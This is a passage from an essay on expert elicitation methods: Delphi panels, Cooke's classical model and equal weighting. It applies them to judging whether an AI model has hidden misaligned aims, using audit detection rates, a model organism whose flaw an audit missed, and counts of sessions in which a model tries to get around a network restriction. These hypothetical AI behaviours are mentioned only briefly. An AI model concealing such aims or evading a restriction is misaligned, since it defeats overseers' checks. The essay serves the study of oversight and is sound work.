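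Splitting up a question makes each part easier to estimate, but Murray and colleagues point out that experts may then imagine different mechanisms for different parts, so the combined estimates may not describe any attack that could happen. The work is also slow, with one scenario taking up to a month of part-time effort from people who knew both AI and cybersecurity. This is partly why the group also tried using language models as the experts.

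In a small check of the method, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but one reviewer is very little evidence. The group hopes that the method will also work for loss of control over AI, but they developed and tested it on cyberattacks, where an expert has many past incidents to compare an estimate with.

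Neither project asked its experts about the aims of one particular model. The Delphi panel's 17% is an estimate for AI in general over five years, and an expert could give that answer while thinking any given model is harmless. The cyber estimates concern what people could do with a model of a given ability, regardless of its aims.

### Ten experts and one model

To assess a single model, the organisers might recruit two people who run behavioural audits, two who study models' internals, two who know how such models are trained, one security specialist, two forecasters and a statistician. They would have good reason to favour variety over seniority, since neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted who did well in the small Australian study. They would give everyone the same evidence and a definition of misaligned aims that says which cases count. Each panellist would then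 estimate the probability that the model has such aims and the chance that the audit would have found them.

The figures below are invented to show what could happen. The audit found nothing, and the ten panellists, labelled A to J, gave these percentages.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
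| After discussion | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 15 | 12 |

J had counted the model's habit of pushing past obstacles as an aim, although the written definition excluded it. Once that was clear, J lowered their estimate from 40% to 12%. This correction, which didn't come from anyone learning more about the model, accounts for most of the fall in the panel's average from 9.6% to 6.3%.

Before looking at the audit, Expert A put the chance of misaligned aims at 10%, and Expert I put it at 30%. Expert A thought the audit would catch nine cases of misalignment in ten, while Expert I thought it would catch four. During the discussion, an auditor described a model organism whose flaw the audit had missed. Expert A lowered the detection rate to eight in ten. Expert I raised it to six after learning that the flaw had been unusually hard to trigger. With these revised rates, a clean audit lowers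 Expert A's estimate of the chance of misaligned aims to 2% and Expert I's to 15%.

Even if Experts A and I had agreed that the audit had a 70% detection rate, A would have put the probability of misalignment at about 3% and I at about 11%. The remaining gap comes from their initial estimates, which may depend on how each thinks training shapes goals. Discussion with colleagues can correct a misunderstanding about an audit more easily than it can change a view about training that took years to form.

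Some practical problems would be worse than in the Australian study. Few people know enough to serve on such a panel, and many of them have worked together, so they might recognise who wrote an anonymous argument. If the panel included the developer's own staff, some might hesitate to call the model dangerous in front of a colleague or manager. Keeping final estimates private helps only if managers can't work out who gave which number. The developer would also have to let outsiders see confidential training records, or the panel would be discussing the developer's own summary.

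### Does agreement mean accuracy?

Experts' answers usually move closer together once they see each other's. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reports that in RAND's experiments, a wide spread of answers in the first round shrank steadily in later ones. People can converge without learning anything, so a narrower spread doesn't necessarily mean the group is closer to the truth.

Suppose that all the experts simply move towards the median. If expert *i* starts at *x*ᵢ, the median is *m*, and everyone moves the same fraction *k* of the way, the new estimates are

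*x*ᵢ + *k*(*m* − *x*ᵢ).

If each expert moves a fraction *k* of the way towards the group's median, the median does not change and the spread shrinks to 1 − *k* of what it was. Five experts who start at 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60% and move halfway end up at 6%, 7.5%, 10%, 20% and 35%. They now disagree half as much, but the group's answer is still 10%, so it is no more accurate than before. Many individuals will look more accurate, because people with extreme answers are often far from the truth. This may partly explain why the individuals in the Australian study improved much more than their average did.

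Feedback improves the median only if people with worse answers move further than people with better ones. In RAND's 1968 experiments, how much people changed their answers depended on their distance from the truth as well as from the median. That makes sense for general-knowledge questions, where someone who remembers the answer can keep it while those who are guessing move. On a panel judging a model's aims, the nearest equivalent is someone who has read the raw transcripts or knows how a particular training environment worked. Discussion should help most when panellists hold different pieces of relevant evidence, and least when they have all read the same report and differ in how worried they are.

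Delphi's treatment of outliers may also bring back some of the pressure to conform that it was meant to remove. If experts have to defend their answers only when those fall outside the middle half, the easiest response is to move inside it. An expert who alone notices a serious problem would have to write a justification in every round, while nine who missed it would not have to write anything. Organisers could reduce this pressure by asking everyone for reasons.

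Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, went much further and judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated in principle, and probably in practice too. He thought it might have some use for generating ideas informally, but that researchers should otherwise replace it with properly designed questionnaires and experiments. He was right that a procedure for producing agreement needs testing against known answers, and many who used Delphi for long-range forecasts could not do this.

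Later experiments gave Delphi more support. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed the studies that had compared it with alternatives. In twelve studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than pooled estimates from people who never interacted; they were less accurate in two and about the same in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and about the same in two. But there was no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured procedures. The laboratory versions also often differed a good deal from the original, which made it hard to draw conclusions about Delphi in general. I think these results are a decent reason to prefer Delphi to an ordinary committee when the experts can know something useful about the answer, but they're much weaker evidence about questions that nobody has ever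 been able to check.

### Disagreements that survive argument

Sometimes the experts do not converge. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in the summer and autumn of 2022. Experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) spent months exchanging arguments, with prizes for persuading others. Few people changed their minds, and at the end the median AI expert gave about a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 0.4%.

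The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive exercise, which Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Belief Updating in AI-Risk Debates*. Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven who were sceptical discussed the question for eight weeks. At the end, their median probabilities of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were about 20% for the worried group and 0.1% for the sceptics. Misunderstanding does not seem to explain much of the remaining gap.

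In more recent forecasts, experts and superforecasters were closer together on some questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. But this was a survey on different questions from the tournament's, so it doesn't show that arguing closed the earlier gap.

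The survey does show a useful way to find the source of a disagreement. Forecasters gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% in the slow case and 10% in the rapid one. Two people who agreed on both figures could still give very different overall forecasts if they expected different rates of progress. A panel judging one model's aims could similarly ask each expert for one credence assuming the audit catches nine in ten hidden goals and another assuming it catches three in ten.

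This kind of panel would have some advantages over the tournament, because its members would be judging a system that already exists and could settle some disputes by running another test. Their different starting points could still keep them from agreeing, as A's and I's did. If half the panel ends up near 1% and the other half near 20%, nobody on the panel holds the average view of about 10%, so the organisers should publish both clusters with their reasons. A developer deciding whether to release the model would still want to know which half to believe, and more discussion is unlikely to settle that.

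## The case for weighting experts by tested accuracy: Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke tests the experts to decide which half of a split panel to believe. In the classical model, which he developed at Delft University of Technology, experts answer seed questions as well as the target questions, and those who do well on the seeds get more weight on the targets. The name comes from classical hypothesis testing, because the method treats an expert's stated probabilities as a hypothesis and checks how well the data fit it.

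### Why test experts?

Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, reviewed 45 panels that used the method. They argue that expert judgments used as scientific data should meet scientific standards. They require that outsiders can check the data and reproduce the result, that the method encourages experts to say what they really think, and that the organisers don't judge the experts in advance. The fourth requirement is empirical control, which means comparing the experts' numbers with observations. A well-run Delphi exercise could meet the first three requirements, but it doesn't include this comparison.

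Cooke and Goossens argue that experts can be tested even when nobody can observe the answer to the main question, because any field with real expertise has some relevant measurements. Researchers won't directly measure how toxic a substance is to humans, for example, but they may have measured its toxicity in other species, and those measurements can supply seed questions. They think a panel is unsuitable for finding the speed of light, which physicists have already measured, or the preferences of a god, on which there are no experts in the relevant sense. If the organisers can't find suitable seeds, Cooke and Goossens would have them give up the claim to a scientifically tested result and settle for a survey of opinion or a balance between interested parties.

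The strongest practical reason for testing experts is that many do badly. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, looked at 33 panels run between 2006 and March 2015. Only 87 of about 320 experts had a statistical accuracy score above 0.05. If the others' probabilities had been right, results as bad as theirs would have occurred at most one time in 20. About a third of the experts scored below 0.0001. All were established in their fields, and asking colleagues would not have identified the good ones. In the studies that Colson and Cooke cite, experts' ratings of each other tracked publications and years of experience but not performance.

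The seed questions have to come from the experts' own field. Experts do no better than other people on general-knowledge questions such as the population of Venice, and their scores on these don't predict how well they do on their own subject. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution clearly outscored its students on technical questions.

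Clients sometimes ask Cooke and Goossens whether they really mean to score experts "like school children". They answer that without scores they could never validate the experts or their combined assessments. When clients object that experts will never accept being scored, Cooke and Goossens reply that they have done it many times and that the experts like it.

### From three numbers to a score

For each question, an expert gives three values, called the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second, and a 95% chance that it is below the third. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* reproduces a question put to ice-sheet experts: how many millimetres would run-off from Greenland add to sea level by 2100 if the world warmed by 5°C?

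The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert's quantiles are right, the true values should fall into these bins with probabilities

*p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

Once the organisers know the answers to the *N* seeds, they work out the share that fell into each bin, *s* = (*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃, *s*₄). They measure the gap between *s* and *p* with a quantity called relative information:

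*I*(*s*, *p*) = *s*₁ ln(*s*₁/*p*₁) + *s*₂ ln(*s*₂/*p*₂) + *s*₃ ln(*s*₃/*p*₃) + *s*₄ ln(*s*₄/*p*₄).

This is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as the difference between them increases. If the quantiles are right and the seeds are independent, with many seeds 2*N*·*I*(*s*, *p*) follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, because any three shares determine the fourth. The statistical accuracy score is the p-value of this number, the probability that an expert whose quantiles were right would get a result at least this bad by chance. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a score near 0 means bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the mismatch.

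Cooke uses the p-value to grade experts, whereas scientists usually compare it with a threshold to accept or reject a hypothesis. Colson and Cooke illustrate the scale with a simpler test, which checks only whether the truth fell between an expert's 5% and 95% values. A well-calibrated expert will miss three or more times out of ten with probability 0.07, four or more with probability 0.01, and five or more with probability 0.002.

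An expert can be accurate by giving intervals too wide to be useful, so a second score, information, measures how concentrated the expert's answers are compared with a background distribution. The background is usually uniform over a range that covers every expert's answers and the true value, plus 10% at each end. The organisers spread each of the expert's probabilities *p*ₖ (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%) evenly within its bin. If *r*ₖ is the fraction of the range that bin *k* covers, the information score for a question is the sum of *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*r*ₖ) over the four bins. The expert's overall information score is the average across questions.

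Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give examples for a quantity between 0 and 100. An expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 gets an information score of 0.55. One who answers 5, 15 and 25, an interval half as wide, gets 1.21. But an expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 gets 1.15 despite the wider interval, because the answer puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

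### Weights and the cutoff

An expert's weight, before the organisers scale the weights to add up to one, is

statistical accuracy × information if accuracy is at least α, and 0 otherwise.

The cutoff α is a minimum accuracy score. For each target question, the organisers average the experts' distributions using the scaled weights, which gives a linear pool. In one variant, they calculate the weights using each expert's information score for that question instead of the expert's average information score, so an expert who gives a wide interval on an unfamiliar question counts for less on that question.

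Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes three ways to set the cutoff. The organisers can treat the pool as another expert, score it on the seeds, and choose the cutoff that gives the pool the highest combined score. This typically leaves only one or two experts with weight. The organisers can also use a fixed threshold such as 0.05 or 0.01. Or they can set the cutoff so low that every expert gets some weight, although doing so after seeing the results undermines the experts' incentive to be honest.

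In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, one expert received all the weight. They argue that the experts given zero weight are still useful, because they help to set the range of possible answers and let the organisers see how much the result would change if the best expert had not taken part. Even so, a developer who assembled ten people from different specialities might be reluctant to act on what amounts to one person's opinion, especially if that person knows only one of the four kinds of evidence about a model's aims.

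### Two experts and ten seeds

Suppose two experts, who are not among the ten panellists in the earlier example, answer the same ten seeds. The table shows how many true values fell into each of their bins.

| | Below the 5% value | 5% value to median | Median to 95% value | Above the 95% value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

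Expert A's shares are *s* = (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), so

2*N*·*I* = 20 × [0.2 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 ln(0.4/0.45)] ≈ 0.89,

which gives a statistical accuracy of about 0.83. For Expert B, *s* = (0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3), and

2*N*·*I* = 20 × [0.6 ln(0.3/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.2/0.45)] ≈ 15.0,

which gives about 0.002.

Suppose that A's information score is 1 and B's is 2. A's unscaled weight is then 0.83 and B's is about 0.004, so A gets more than 99% of the total weight. With a cutoff of 0.05, B gets no weight. Without a cutoff, B would have to be more than 400 times as informative as A to match A's weight, but information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of about three or less. Cooke designed the weights this way so that experts can't make up for being wrong by sounding sure.

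The method separates A from B well, but it is less trustworthy when experts are closer in accuracy. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same 5% and 95% values on ten seeds and differed only in four of their medians. On those four questions, one expert's median exactly matched the true value. A true value equal to the median counts as falling in the lower bin, so the shares of true values in this expert's bins were (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1), which gave an accuracy score of 0.39. The other expert, whose medians were worse, scored 0.83. Hanea and Nane conclude that both are well calibrated and that nobody should read much into the difference. But the weights are based on the scores, so if the two were equally informative, the expert with the worse medians would get about twice as much weight.

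Ten seeds are also few for this kind of test. An expert whose quantiles are right should expect half a true value in each outer bin, but the actual count must be a whole number, so the highest possible score with ten seeds is 0.83. The chi-square approximation is poor with so few seeds. Cooke acknowledges that ten seeds can reveal only large differences between experts, but defends the number as a compromise because differences within panels are usually large. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 seeds when the organisers have at least a day and at most 35 target questions.

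More seeds help less if their answers depend on the same thing. In one panel that Cooke and Goossens describe, the 16 seeds were office rents in four Dutch cities over four quarters. Only four of the true values were above the median of the equally weighted pool, which one weak year in the property market could explain. Calleo (2026) simulated such seeds in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. A test using the standard score should have rejected 5% of perfectly calibrated experts, but it rejected up to 68%. He also estimates that 18 to 21 seeds in three social-science studies were worth only 11 to 13 independent ones. In his model, if every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, then however many there are, they are worth no more than about 15 independent ones. Organisers who took all their seeds from tests of a single AI model could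 easily have this problem, because one surprise about its training might affect most of the answers.

### Why honesty pays in the long run

Experts who know how the scoring works might misstate their beliefs to get more weight. A scoring rule is a formula that turns stated probabilities and outcomes into a score. It is strictly proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by stating what they believe. Cooke proved that the classical model's weights have this property asymptotically, as the number of seeds grows very large.

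Suppose an expert tries to look more informative by narrowing her intervals, reporting as her 5% and 95% values what she privately considers her 10% and 90% values. She should then expect the true values to fall into her bins in the shares (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), for which *I*(*s*, *p*) is about 0.044. The test multiplies this by 2*N*, so narrowing lowers her accuracy score more when there are more seeds. If the shares come out exactly as she expects, her score is 0.83 with ten seeds, 0.03 with 100 and 0.0005 with 200. Her gain in information doesn't depend on the number of seeds, so with enough of them she loses far more in accuracy than she gains in information.

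Without a cutoff, an expert could earn a large weight by making her intervals so narrow that they miss almost every true value. Her accuracy score would be tiny but not zero, her information score could rise without limit, and her weight depends on the product of the two. The cutoff reduces her weight to zero.

With ten seeds the incentive is much weaker. Expert A's shares are exactly what the shading expert would expect to get, and they earn the highest score available. An honest expert could easily get the same result, so this doesn't mean that A was shading, but it shows that ten seeds do little to discourage mild overconfidence.

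Strict propriety can also lower a panel's score. In the office-rent panel, pooling the best-calibrated expert with the third-best would have scored higher than using the best alone, but the rules didn't allow giving weight to the third-best expert and none to the second. Cooke and Goossens accept the lower score because weights that don't follow individual performance would look haphazard and might encourage experts to game the system.

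The incentive also applies only to answers that the organisers will score. An expert with a stake in the outcome, such as a developer's employee on a panel about that developer's model, could answer the seeds honestly and slant their answers to the targets, if they can tell which are which. Hanea and Nane mention mixing seeds and targets in random order, but experts will recognise some questions about the past as seeds. Questions about results that aren't out yet are harder to recognise as seeds.

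### Invasive species in the Great Lakes

Colson and Cooke describe a study by Rothlisberger and colleagues, who wanted to know what invasive species had cost the US side of the Great Lakes. Ocean-going ships brought these species in through the St. Lawrence Seaway. The Seaway's savings in transport costs are easy to estimate, but nobody can observe what fishing in the lakes would be worth today if the Seaway had never opened.

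The researchers recruited nine academics, consultants and government scientists. The 13 seeds covered the state of the lakes in 2006, including how much fish commercial boats landed, how many days people spent fishing for sport, and what users of untreated lake water paid. US agencies published the true values in annual reports after the experts had answered. The 41 target questions covered the same quantities in 2025, and what they would have been in both years without the ship-borne species.

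The nine experts' accuracy scores ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and only two experts received any weight. Their weighted pool scored 0.928 on the seed questions, compared with 0.044 for a pool that weighted all nine equally. However, the organisers had used those same seed questions to choose the weights. The two pools gave similar medians for the target questions, but the equally weighted pool's 90% intervals were 34% wider on average.

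In the weighted pool, the median annual loss was $5.3 million for commercial fishing, $106 million for sport fishing and $27 million for users of untreated water. The estimate for sport fishing was by far the most uncertain, with a 5% chance that the loss exceeded $800 million. The experts were so unsure about wildlife watching that the researchers left it out. The researchers extrapolated over the next fifty years and found that preventing new invasions would avoid about $1.45 billion in losses in the United States, slightly more than the $1.41 billion that the Seaway would save in transport costs. On these figures, closing the Seaway to ocean-going ships would take 49 years to pay off.

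Some of the target questions resemble questions about a model's hidden aims, because nobody will ever see the lakes of 2006 without the invaders. The seed questions tested whether experts could judge the lakes as they were, and an expert could do that well but still misjudge how the lakes would have developed without the invaders. Colson and Cooke say that people who don't think the seeds fairly indicate ability on the targets will reject the weights, and no further calculation can resolve their objection.

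### A yes-or-no question asked once

The quantities in the Great Lakes study were measured in pounds, days and dollars. But "Does this model have misaligned aims?" is a yes-or-no question, so it has no 5% value or median, and the organisers can't use the four bins.

The organisers could score experts on quantities and then apply the resulting weights to their credences about misaligned aims. Hanea and Nane advise against mixing formats. They say seeds and targets should either all be quantities or all be discrete outcomes, and they see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. They cite a couple of studies in which experts who were good at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other.

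### Asking about rates instead

One adaptation is to ask experts about something measurable, such as the percentage of 100,000 coding sessions in which the AI model will try to get around a network restriction. An expert might answer 0.005%, 0.03% and 0.4%. The organisers can then run the sessions, count the attempts, and use the classical model unchanged. When answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, as they might for rare behaviour, Hanea and Nane recommend a background distribution that is uniform on a logarithmic scale.

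Quantiles are hard to state for very rare behaviour because counts are whole numbers. Hanea and Nane give the example of an expert who is asked how many of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased, and whose median is one. The only lower value for the 5% quantile is zero, but that would imply a 5% chance of fewer than zero diseased reefs. The same problem would arise with a behaviour that a model shows once or twice in a whole test. The organisers would need to run enough sessions to see dozens of cases, or ask about something more common.

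Someone still has to connect the measured rate to the model's aims. Cooke and Goossens faced a similar problem in work on how radioactive material moves through soil, plants and animals. The mathematical models used coefficients that no expert could judge, even at the institutes that had built the models. But experts could give quantiles for measurable quantities that depended on those coefficients. The analysts then worked backwards to find distributions for the coefficients that would reproduce the experts' answers, a technique called probabilistic inversion.

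A simple version for a panel on AI could use three probabilities. Suppose the panel gives an 8% chance that the model will break a certain rule in more than 1% of sessions. It also judges that this would have a 60% chance of happening if the model had misaligned aims and a 2% chance if it didn't. The credence *c* that fits these answers satisfies

0.60*c* + 0.02(1 − *c*) = 0.08,

so *c* is about 10%. If the panel had said 5% instead of 2%, *c* would be about 5.5%. The organisers can check the 8% forecast against what happens, at least over many such forecasts. But they can test the other two probabilities only on models whose aims they already know, and a change of three percentage points in one of them nearly halves the result.

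Using measurable quantities doesn't guarantee good answers either. On a nuclear panel about radioactive material in soil, four experts answered 31 seed questions, and all did badly. The weighted and equally weighted pools both had an accuracy score of about 0.0001. Cooke and Goossens re-analysed the data without finding a satisfactory explanation, and attributed the poor scores to bad luck and the small number of experts. The seed questions couldn't fix the panel's answers, but without them the client would have had no warning that the experts were inaccurate.

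### Scoring probabilities on yes-or-no seeds

The other adaptation keeps the question about aims and uses seeds that also have yes-or-no answers. Experts give a probability for each seed, and the organisers score them with a strictly proper rule. The best known is the Brier score, a penalty of (*r* − *x*)², where *r* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an expert believes the probability is *q*, their expected penalty is

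*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*r* − *q*)².

The expert can't change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only if *r* = *q*. An expert who believes 20% expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying so, about 0.18 for saying 5%, and 0.20 for saying zero. The rule would not be proper without the squares. If the penalty were the distance between *r* and *x*, the same expert would expect 0.32 for an honest answer and 0.20 for saying zero.

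The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, gives a penalty of −ln of the probability that the expert assigned to what happened. It differs most from the Brier score when an expert has nearly ruled out something that then happens. The Brier penalty is about 0.90 for an expert who gave the event a 5% chance and nearly 1.00 for one who gave it 0.1%, while the logarithmic penalties are 3.0 and 6.9. The logarithmic score may be the better choice for a panel whose worst mistake would be to call a dangerous model almost certainly safe.

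Organisers then have to turn penalties into weights, which can undo the incentive to be honest. If two experts have average Brier penalties of 0.05 and 0.10, weights proportional to one minus the penalty are 51% and 49%, so the test hardly matters. Weights proportional to one divided by the penalty are 67% and 33%. But with a single seed question, the second formula gives infinite weight to anyone who says 0% or 100% and is right, which gives experts a reason to overstate their confidence. The problem shrinks as the number of seed questions grows.

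Cooke has a more basic objection to scoring each question separately and adding up the scores. If an expert gives a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 coin tosses, the total score is the same whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, even though 100 heads would show that the expert was wrong about the coin. He also describes two rain forecasters who use the same probabilities equally often. One is perfectly calibrated, but the other, who is very poorly calibrated, gets the better quadratic score (the Brier score on a different scale).

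For example, suppose two forecasters each give a 60% chance of rain on 100 days and a 40% chance on another 100. For the first, it rains on 60 of the 60% days and 40 of the 40% days, and the average Brier penalty is 0.24. For the second, it rains on every 60% day and no 40% day, and the average penalty is only 0.16. Someone who knew the second forecaster's record would find the forecasts useful and read "60%" as "certain", but a linear pool would average in the 60% unchanged.

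Cooke's own version for yes-or-no questions tests calibration directly. In *Calibrating experts' probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, Hanea and Nane (2019) explain that experts place each event in one of ten probability bins, with midpoints at 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. For each bin, the organisers compare the share of events that happened with the midpoint, again using relative information. They add up the results and convert the total into a p-value. As a rule of thumb, each bin needs at least four expected occurrences and four expected non-occurrences. The 5% bin alone would need 80 questions, and all ten would need nearly 300, even if the expert spread the answers ideally. Hanea and Nane know of only a couple of real applications of this version.

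One proposed substitute works with fewer questions. It compares the total number of events that happened with the total implied by the expert's probabilities. However, errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, suppose an expert puts ten events in the 5% bin and ten in the 95% bin, and three of the first ten and seven of the second ten happen. The expert was badly overconfident about both groups, but still gets a perfect score because the probabilities implied ten events in total and ten happened.

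Low probabilities make every version harder, and many credences about a model's aims will be low. Suppose each seed event has a 5% chance of happening, one expert always says 2%, and another always says 10%. The first expert is closer to the truth, so their Brier penalty should be lower by 0.0016 per question on average. Luck easily hides a difference that small, and it would take about 1,900 independent seeds for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error. Hanea and Nane expect most studies to manage tens of seeds at best. That may be enough to identify an expert who keeps giving high probabilities to things that never happen, but not to tell whether 2% or 10% is the better estimate for a rare event.

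## The case for equal weights, and the choice of pooling formula

People who favour equal weights don't have to believe that all experts are equally good. They can accept that some are better and still doubt that ten or twenty seed questions will reveal which ones. Averaging is cheap, works for any kind of question, and comes with a modest guarantee. Under the Brier score,

average penalty of the experts = penalty of their average + variance of their estimates.

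The variance is never negative, so the average does at least as well as a randomly chosen panel member is expected to do. This is true even if the experts are biased or all make the same mistake. Equal weights are therefore a decent baseline for judging other schemes, though this doesn't prove that they are best.

### What bad weights cost

Suppose two experts make unbiased, independent errors, with an average squared error of 1 for the first and 2 for the second. Equal weights give their combined estimate an average squared error of 0.75. The best possible weights, two thirds for the first expert and one third for the second, reduce it to 0.67. But if the organisers mistake the worse expert for the better one and reverse those weights, it rises to 1. Compared with equal weights, the organisers gain 0.08 when they rank the experts correctly and lose 0.25 when they don't, so they need to be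 right three times in four to break even.

If the errors are normally distributed, five independent seeds would identify the better expert about 77% of the time, and ten about 86%. Ten good seeds would therefore narrowly justify these weights. Giving the better expert all the weight, as the classical model often does, is riskier. Even when the organisers choose correctly, the error is 1, because nobody else's errors offset that expert's own. This approach beats equal weights only if the other expert's squared errors are more than three times as large.

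Economists have the same problem when they combine forecasts. They have known since the 1960s how to calculate the weights that minimise the combined forecast's error, but weights estimated from past forecasts often do no better than a simple average. They call this the forecast combination puzzle and usually attribute it to errors in estimating the weights. In a standard regression, these errors are of the order of (*m* − 1)/*T* for *m* forecasters and *T* past forecasts. That is 0.045 for ten forecasters with 200 past forecasts, but 0.9 for ten experts with ten seed questions. The formula is only a rough guide for the classical model, which scores each expert separately instead of running a regression, but it shows how little data a panel has.

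Weights can also depend on how the organisers ask the question. *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* describes a panel whose members were weighted by their answers to a seed question. When the experts answered by filling in a histogram, two of them received more than 90% of the weight, although they gave opposing answers to the main question. With another format the weights were more even. Weighting lowered the panel's mean estimate from 0.10 to 0.09 with the histogram and raised it from 0.14 to 0.19 with the other format. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* reports that in most of the health studies it reviewed, the researchers did not think they had enough justification for unequal weights.

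### Clemen's objection

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the classical model performs out of sample, on questions not used to set the weights. Its supporters had mostly compared it with equal weights in-sample, using the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the result. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report an in-sample comparison for 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in all but one. But the organisers choose the cutoff to maximise this same score, so performance weights could often score higher even if they partly reflected luck.

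Researchers can rarely check the answers to the target questions, so they use cross-validation, setting the weights on some of the seed questions and testing them on the others. Clemen left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored the pool on the missing question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favorable to performance weights would occur by chance about one time in five.

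Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that leaving out one seed is biased against performance weights, because it helps the experts who did badly on that seed. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that lands heads five times in ten. One expert had given heads a probability of 80% and the other 20%. If the weights are proportional to the probability each expert gave to the observed results, the two get equal weight and the pooled probability of heads is 50%. If one tail is left out, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the pool is scored on that tail after giving tails only 32%. Leaving out each of the ten tosses in turn makes the pool's likelihood about a hundredth of what it is with equal weights. The bias is real, but the example also supports Clemen's worry, since removing one toss in ten changed the weights from equal to four to one.

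Cooke then took 13 studies with at least 16 seeds each and split each study's seeds in half. He set the weights on one half, tested them on the other, and swapped the halves. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, the probability of doing better in at least 20 by chance would be about 0.005. (Cooke gives 0.0012, which is the probability for 21 or more.) They weren't fully independent, because each study had two comparisons with the same experts.

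### The out-of-sample index

Colson and Cooke went further by testing the 33 studies on every possible split in which 80% of the seeds set the weights. In a study with ten seeds, there are 45 ways to choose eight. For each choice they set the weights on the eight, then scored both pools on the other two by multiplying statistical accuracy by information. Their index is

average score of the performance-weighted pool / average score of the equally weighted pool.

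The index was above 1, favouring performance weights, in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of this would be less than one in a thousand. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

But performance weights won by much less out of sample than in-sample. In the 33 studies, the typical ratio between the two pools' scores fell from 3.36 in-sample to 1.44 out of sample. In the Great Lakes study, where performance weights had won easily in-sample, the index was only 1.02. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, performance weights also won in-sample, but the index was 0.44.

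Colson and Cooke chose to set the weights with 80% of the seeds because weights based on fewer seeds vary too much and are less like the ones the study would use. The result depends somewhat on this choice. When 20% of the seeds set the weights, performance weights did better than equal weights in only 19 of the 33 studies, which could easily be chance, but they did better significantly more often at every size from 50% up. But in a study with ten seeds, using 80% to set the weights leaves only two to test them.

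### What the critics still dispute

One dispute is about what the index rewards. Across the 49 studies, the equally weighted pool's out-of-sample statistical accuracy averaged 0.54, compared with 0.43 for the performance-weighted pool. The performance-weighted pool still scored higher on the index because it was more informative. Cooke and colleagues consider this a good trade, since doubling the information score roughly halves the width of the 90% interval, and 0.43 is still close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated assessor would average. Someone deciding whether a model is dangerous might prefer the wider, better-calibrated interval. A single credence about misaligned aims also has no interval to narrow, so these results are little evidence of whether performance weights would improve it.

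A second concern is that the index tests many sets of weights, not the one a client will use. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe a panel of 20 ice-sheet experts, with 16 seed questions. They calculated 560 sets of weights, each from 13 of the seeds. Eight experts received weight in at least one set, and seven of them went from having none of the weight in some sets to all of it in others. They conclude that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights.

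Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts are real. They shuffled answers among the members of each panel a thousand times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mix of real experts' answers. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have been above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. This happened in 20, which is strong evidence that experts differ. They argue that rejecting luck as the explanation also means rejecting equal weights, but this doesn't follow. In the example with two experts, one was better, and equal weights were still the safer choice for anyone who could not identify that expert three times in four.

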